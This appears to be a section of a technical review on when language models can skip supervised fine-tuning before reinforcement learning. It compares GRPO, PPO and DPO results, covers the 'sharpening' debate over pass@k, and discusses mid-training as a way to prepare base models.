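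Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran the closest test for RLHF in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users, using an existing Skywork reward model. Some runs started from the base model, and others started after SFT on 6,000 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half of the runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward model scored only the answer.

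The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks. One of them, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative.

| Model | Reasoning first | Base model | SFT only | GRPO without SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −28.4 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 32.1 |
| | Yes | −28.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | −19.8 | 12.0 | 23.5 | 31.0 |
| | Yes | −20.8 | 18.8 | 29.0 | 34.7 |

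Skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered Llama's score by 22.3 points without written reasoning and 19.8 with it, but lowered Qwen's by only 7.5 and 5.7. Qwen had scored higher before training, which fits the idea that a stronger base model needs SFT less. SFT also removed most of the difference between the two models, which finished about a point apart after both SFT and GRPO.

Two models are too few to establish a rule, and both were poor at chat before training. Qwen's advantage may come more from question-and-answer text in its pretraining than from general ability.

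Llama improved without SFT even though its base model scored −87.6 on WildBench, meaning nearly all its answers were much worse than the reference answers. Training could probably begin only because a reward model, unlike a pass/fail check, can rank bad answers.

Direct GRPO also did better than SFT alone in every comparison. With written reasoning, it raised Qwen's score above the 23.1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model Qwen's developers released. Skipping SFT hurt creative writing more. Without written reasoning, Llama scored 47.5 out of 100 on a story-writing test after direct GRPO and 84.2 after SFT and GRPO. Qwen scored 50.7 and 60.9, respectively.

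The training method mattered as much as the base model. These are the chat scores without written reasoning:

| Method | Llama, no SFT | Llama, after SFT | Qwen, no SFT | Qwen, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −24.0 | 19.3 | 0.9 | 19.0 |
| PPO | 7.3 | 25.2 | −22.0 | 26.5 |
| GRPO | 9.8 | 32.1 | 23.5 | 31.0 |

A strong base model is evidently not enough to make every method work. DPO had the same cold-start problem as in earlier experiments, even though this time the base model wrote the answers being compared. The base model sampled them once, before training, whereas GRPO and PPO kept sampling new answers as the policy improved. PPO's failure on Qwen is harder to explain, because PPO worked on Llama, which is a weaker model.

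### Other reasons for the gap

The comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. Gemini is far stronger than either base model, so the models trained with SFT also learned from its knowledge and style. When Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher instead, Llama reached 33.2 after GRPO, nearly the same as before, but GPT-4.1 mini is also much stronger than the base models. We can't tell from these runs how much of Llama's 22 points came from learning to answer in the right form and how much came from the teacher.

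The runs without SFT also had some help from their prompts, which described a conversation between a user and an assistant and instructed the model to put its response between tags. Such prompts partly substitute for SFT, though the base models' scores show that they had little effect on their own.

The most important confound for RLHF is the reward model. Skywork had built it from a Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions, using comparisons collected elsewhere. A team with no reward model would have to ask annotators to compare the base model's answers, most of which were very poor. The reward model's quality also affects the results. After SFT and GRPO, Llama scored 32.1 with the Skywork reward model and 8.8 with the weaker ArmoRM, a drop about as large as the one from skipping SFT.

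*RLSR* (2025) gets its reward from demonstrations instead. The base model writes several answers to a prompt, and each earns a reward based on how close its embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) is to that of a human-written answer. The paper reports better instruction following than with SFT on the same data. This removes the SFT stage, but developers still have to pay for the demonstrations.

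### How early reinforcement learning can start

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest point in pretraining at which a base model can benefit from reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran GRPO directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO. All the rewards were verifiable, and the problems came from a large set of mathematics questions with worked solutions.

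After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The common Chinchilla guideline for a model of this size is about 20 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, direct GRPO did as well on first attempts as SFT followed by GRPO.

That tie depended on how many demonstrations were used for SFT. The main experiments used one worked solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by GRPO gave the best first-attempt accuracy. SFT alone also beat direct GRPO at pass@8 and pass@32.

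Starting from early checkpoints was also unreliable. With some random seeds, checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad one had almost identical training rewards, but on held-out problems the bad run's reward never rose above 10%, which is what the model earned for correct formatting alone.

Direct GRPO was weaker on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved every checkpoint but stayed behind SFT followed by GRPO throughout pretraining. The researchers tried two changes to the base model:

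| Change to pretraining | Effect on the base model's MATH score | Effect on the gain from direct GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion | Higher | Little change |
| 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics | Higher | Much larger |

With the extra data, GRPO without SFT matched SFT alone on MATH and came closer to SFT followed by GRPO. The extra data included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model in a sense got its demonstrations during pretraining instead of SFT.

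The original training mix was also unusually favourable. A fifth of it was high-quality mathematics, and it included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. A model trained on 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text would probably do worse.

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so the coverage test is useful for base models too. Sampling more answers during training did not make up for low coverage. In a separate test on easy and hard problems, groups of 5 and 64 answers led to similar final accuracy, and the smaller groups usually needed less computation.

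### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

Researchers use the term "sharpening" for the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing answers more common. If this view is right, a developer who skips supervised fine-tuning can't get answers that the base model couldn't already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for it. The paper compares models before and after training with verifiable rewards, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

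AIME 2024, a math competition for strong school students, has 30 problems. A Qwen2.5 7B base model solved 23 of them at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. The researchers read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

They also followed one GRPO run over time. It used 2,000 training problems, and they tested the model on 821 others:

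| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled first-attempt accuracy on held-out problems and barely reduced pass@256. The next 300 steps mostly improved accuracy on the training problems, and pass@256 fell by more than four points. At least some of the drop in pass@256 therefore seems to come from training too long on too few problems.

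Bansal and colleagues dispute the general claim. In their experiments, direct GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32. They saw sharpening only when GRPO followed SFT, in which case pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly. They suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so there was less left to discover through GRPO.

That explanation does not account for the results of Yue and colleagues, who started their mathematics runs from base models without SFT. The Qwen2.5 base models might count as partly fine-tuned if they had already seen many questions with answers, but Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, and it needs a template to answer questions reliably.

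The teams disagree partly because they compared different things. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, SFT raised pass@32 a great deal, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. The final model had about the same pass@32 as the one trained with GRPO directly, and both were well above the base model. Because the starting points differ, GRPO looks like sharpening when it follows SFT and like expansion when it is applied directly to the base model.

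The number of attempts per problem also matters, and one team stopped at 32 while the other went into the hundreds. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and after training it has a 50% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With 32 attempts, the base model would solve about 28% of the problems and the trained model about 60%. With 300 attempts, the base model would solve about 95% and the trained model still about 60%.

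| | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| After training | 30% | 60% | 60% |

After 32 attempts, training appears to have expanded what the model can do, but the results after 256 attempts suggest the opposite.

The base models were also very different. Qwen2.5 7B could already solve 96% of the problems in one benchmark within 256 attempts, so it had almost no room for expansion, while the 1-billion-parameter model had plenty. Qu therefore argues that the question cannot be answered without considering the state of the base model.

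A fair test would run direct GRPO on the early checkpoints and sample about 1,000 answers per problem before and after training, using the same prompt both times. Bansal and colleagues gave their base model eight worked examples and their trained models none, though that probably helped the base model. The dispute was still going on in mid-2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued for gains beyond the base model.

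Preference training often only needs to sharpen a model, making the good answers it already produces more frequent. If a model writes a clear, accurate email once in twenty attempts, making that email its usual answer is a large improvement. If the model never produces good answers, they have to come from another source. Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger one raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, at every k they tried.

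### Preparing the base model with mid-training

Mid-training, the late stage of pretraining on selected data, can supply what the base model lacks. It can use much more material than SFT, and most of that material is ordinary text such as code or textbooks rather than prompts with answers. It also lets developers keep SFT short, which preserves more of the gains from reinforcement learning.

In a small example, Liu and colleagues found that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level that Llama-3.2-3B could reach with reinforcement learning.

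A much larger example is *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe that NVIDIA researchers published in October 2026. The researchers prepared two Nemotron base models to work as coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. About 65% of the training data was natural material from software projects, such as whole repositories, proposed changes and build logs. Another 10% was records of agents at work, 20% was repeated pretraining data to prevent forgetting, and 5% was other long documents.

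Each model received identical SFT with and without mid-training. The 30-billion-parameter model had 500 billion tokens of mid-training, and the 120-billion-parameter model had 280 billion. All the benchmarks below consist of software tasks, and DeepSWE has the longest tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT only | Mid-training, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% |
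| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Larger | DeepSWE | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Most of the gain came from the agent traces. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, mid-training without them raised the SWE-bench Verified score after SFT by less than one point, while mid-training with them raised it by 3.8 points. As with the extra mathematics data, the most helpful material looked a lot like demonstrations.

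Mid-training can also damage a model. At the highest learning rate that Singhal and colleagues compared, the smaller model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 79.7% to 61.7%, even with the repeated pretraining data. At the lowest rate, it fell only to 78.8%, but the gains in coding were smaller. Singhal and colleagues also found that tests of the base model that took little compute did not reliably predict results after SFT, so they judged each recipe by its results after a short, fixed round of SFT.

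The researchers note that each comparison is a single run, so differences of one or two points may be noise. They tested only Nemotron models, mainly on coding, and did not try spending the same number of tokens on longer pretraining or more SFT. Their only reinforcement learning experiment lasted 20 steps with one seed. The model with mid-training kept its lead of about two points, but the run was too short to show whether it would gain more from reinforcement learning.

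They also describe mid-training as an addition to SFT, not a replacement. None of their experiments applied reinforcement learning directly after mid-training, and none used a preference reward model. The evidence for using mid-training to avoid SFT in RLHF therefore comes from the smaller mathematics experiments.

### When to drop supervised fine-tuning

The evidence supports starting from the base model when all of these conditions hold:

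1. The base model answers the prompt and stops, nearly every time, with a simple template or none.
2. It sometimes writes acceptable answers to most of the training prompts. With a verifiable reward, a success rate of about 10% is enough.
3. A good reward model or automatic check already exists, and it can tell the base model's better answers from its worse ones. If annotators still have to compare the model's own answers, a short round of SFT will make their work much more useful.
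4. The training method samples new answers as it goes. GRPO has the best record here, PPO a mixed one, and DPO a poor one.
5. Good demonstrations are hard to get, or the available ones are worse than the model's own best answers.

The fifth condition will often not be met. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's demonstrations, 6,000 would cost about $14, and a similar number raised both Llama's and Qwen's final scores. Skipping SFT makes more sense when no stronger model is available, when the stronger model's licence forbids training on its answers, or when only expensive experts can write good demonstrations.

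Whether supervised fine-tuning can be skipped also depends on the type of task. Yue and colleagues note that open projects in coding and visual reasoning usually start from instruction-tuned models, because applying reinforcement learning directly to base models has been unstable and less effective for these tasks.

Skipping SFT may also help protect the model's other skills. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while direct GRPO hardly changed it. But they used a single subject and ran SFT until it stopped improving. The short, varied SFT that Bhaskar and colleagues used did not lower general-knowledge scores, and Llama's rose from 36.6% to 59.7%. SFT with fewer passes and more varied demonstrations may therefore avoid the problem.

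Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an SFT update and a GRPO update at every step. This gave the highest pass@32 of the methods that used one demonstration per problem, and it preserved other skills about as well as direct GRPO. But first-attempt accuracy was lower, so the method seems better suited to preparing a model for further training than to producing the final model.

If the conditions hold, a short trial can settle whether to skip SFT. The developer can run the planned RLHF from the base model and from a checkpoint fine-tuned on about 1,000 demonstrations, using at least two seeds for each. A trusted judge should then compare the resulting models' answers on held-out prompts. If they perform equally well, the developer can leave SFT out.
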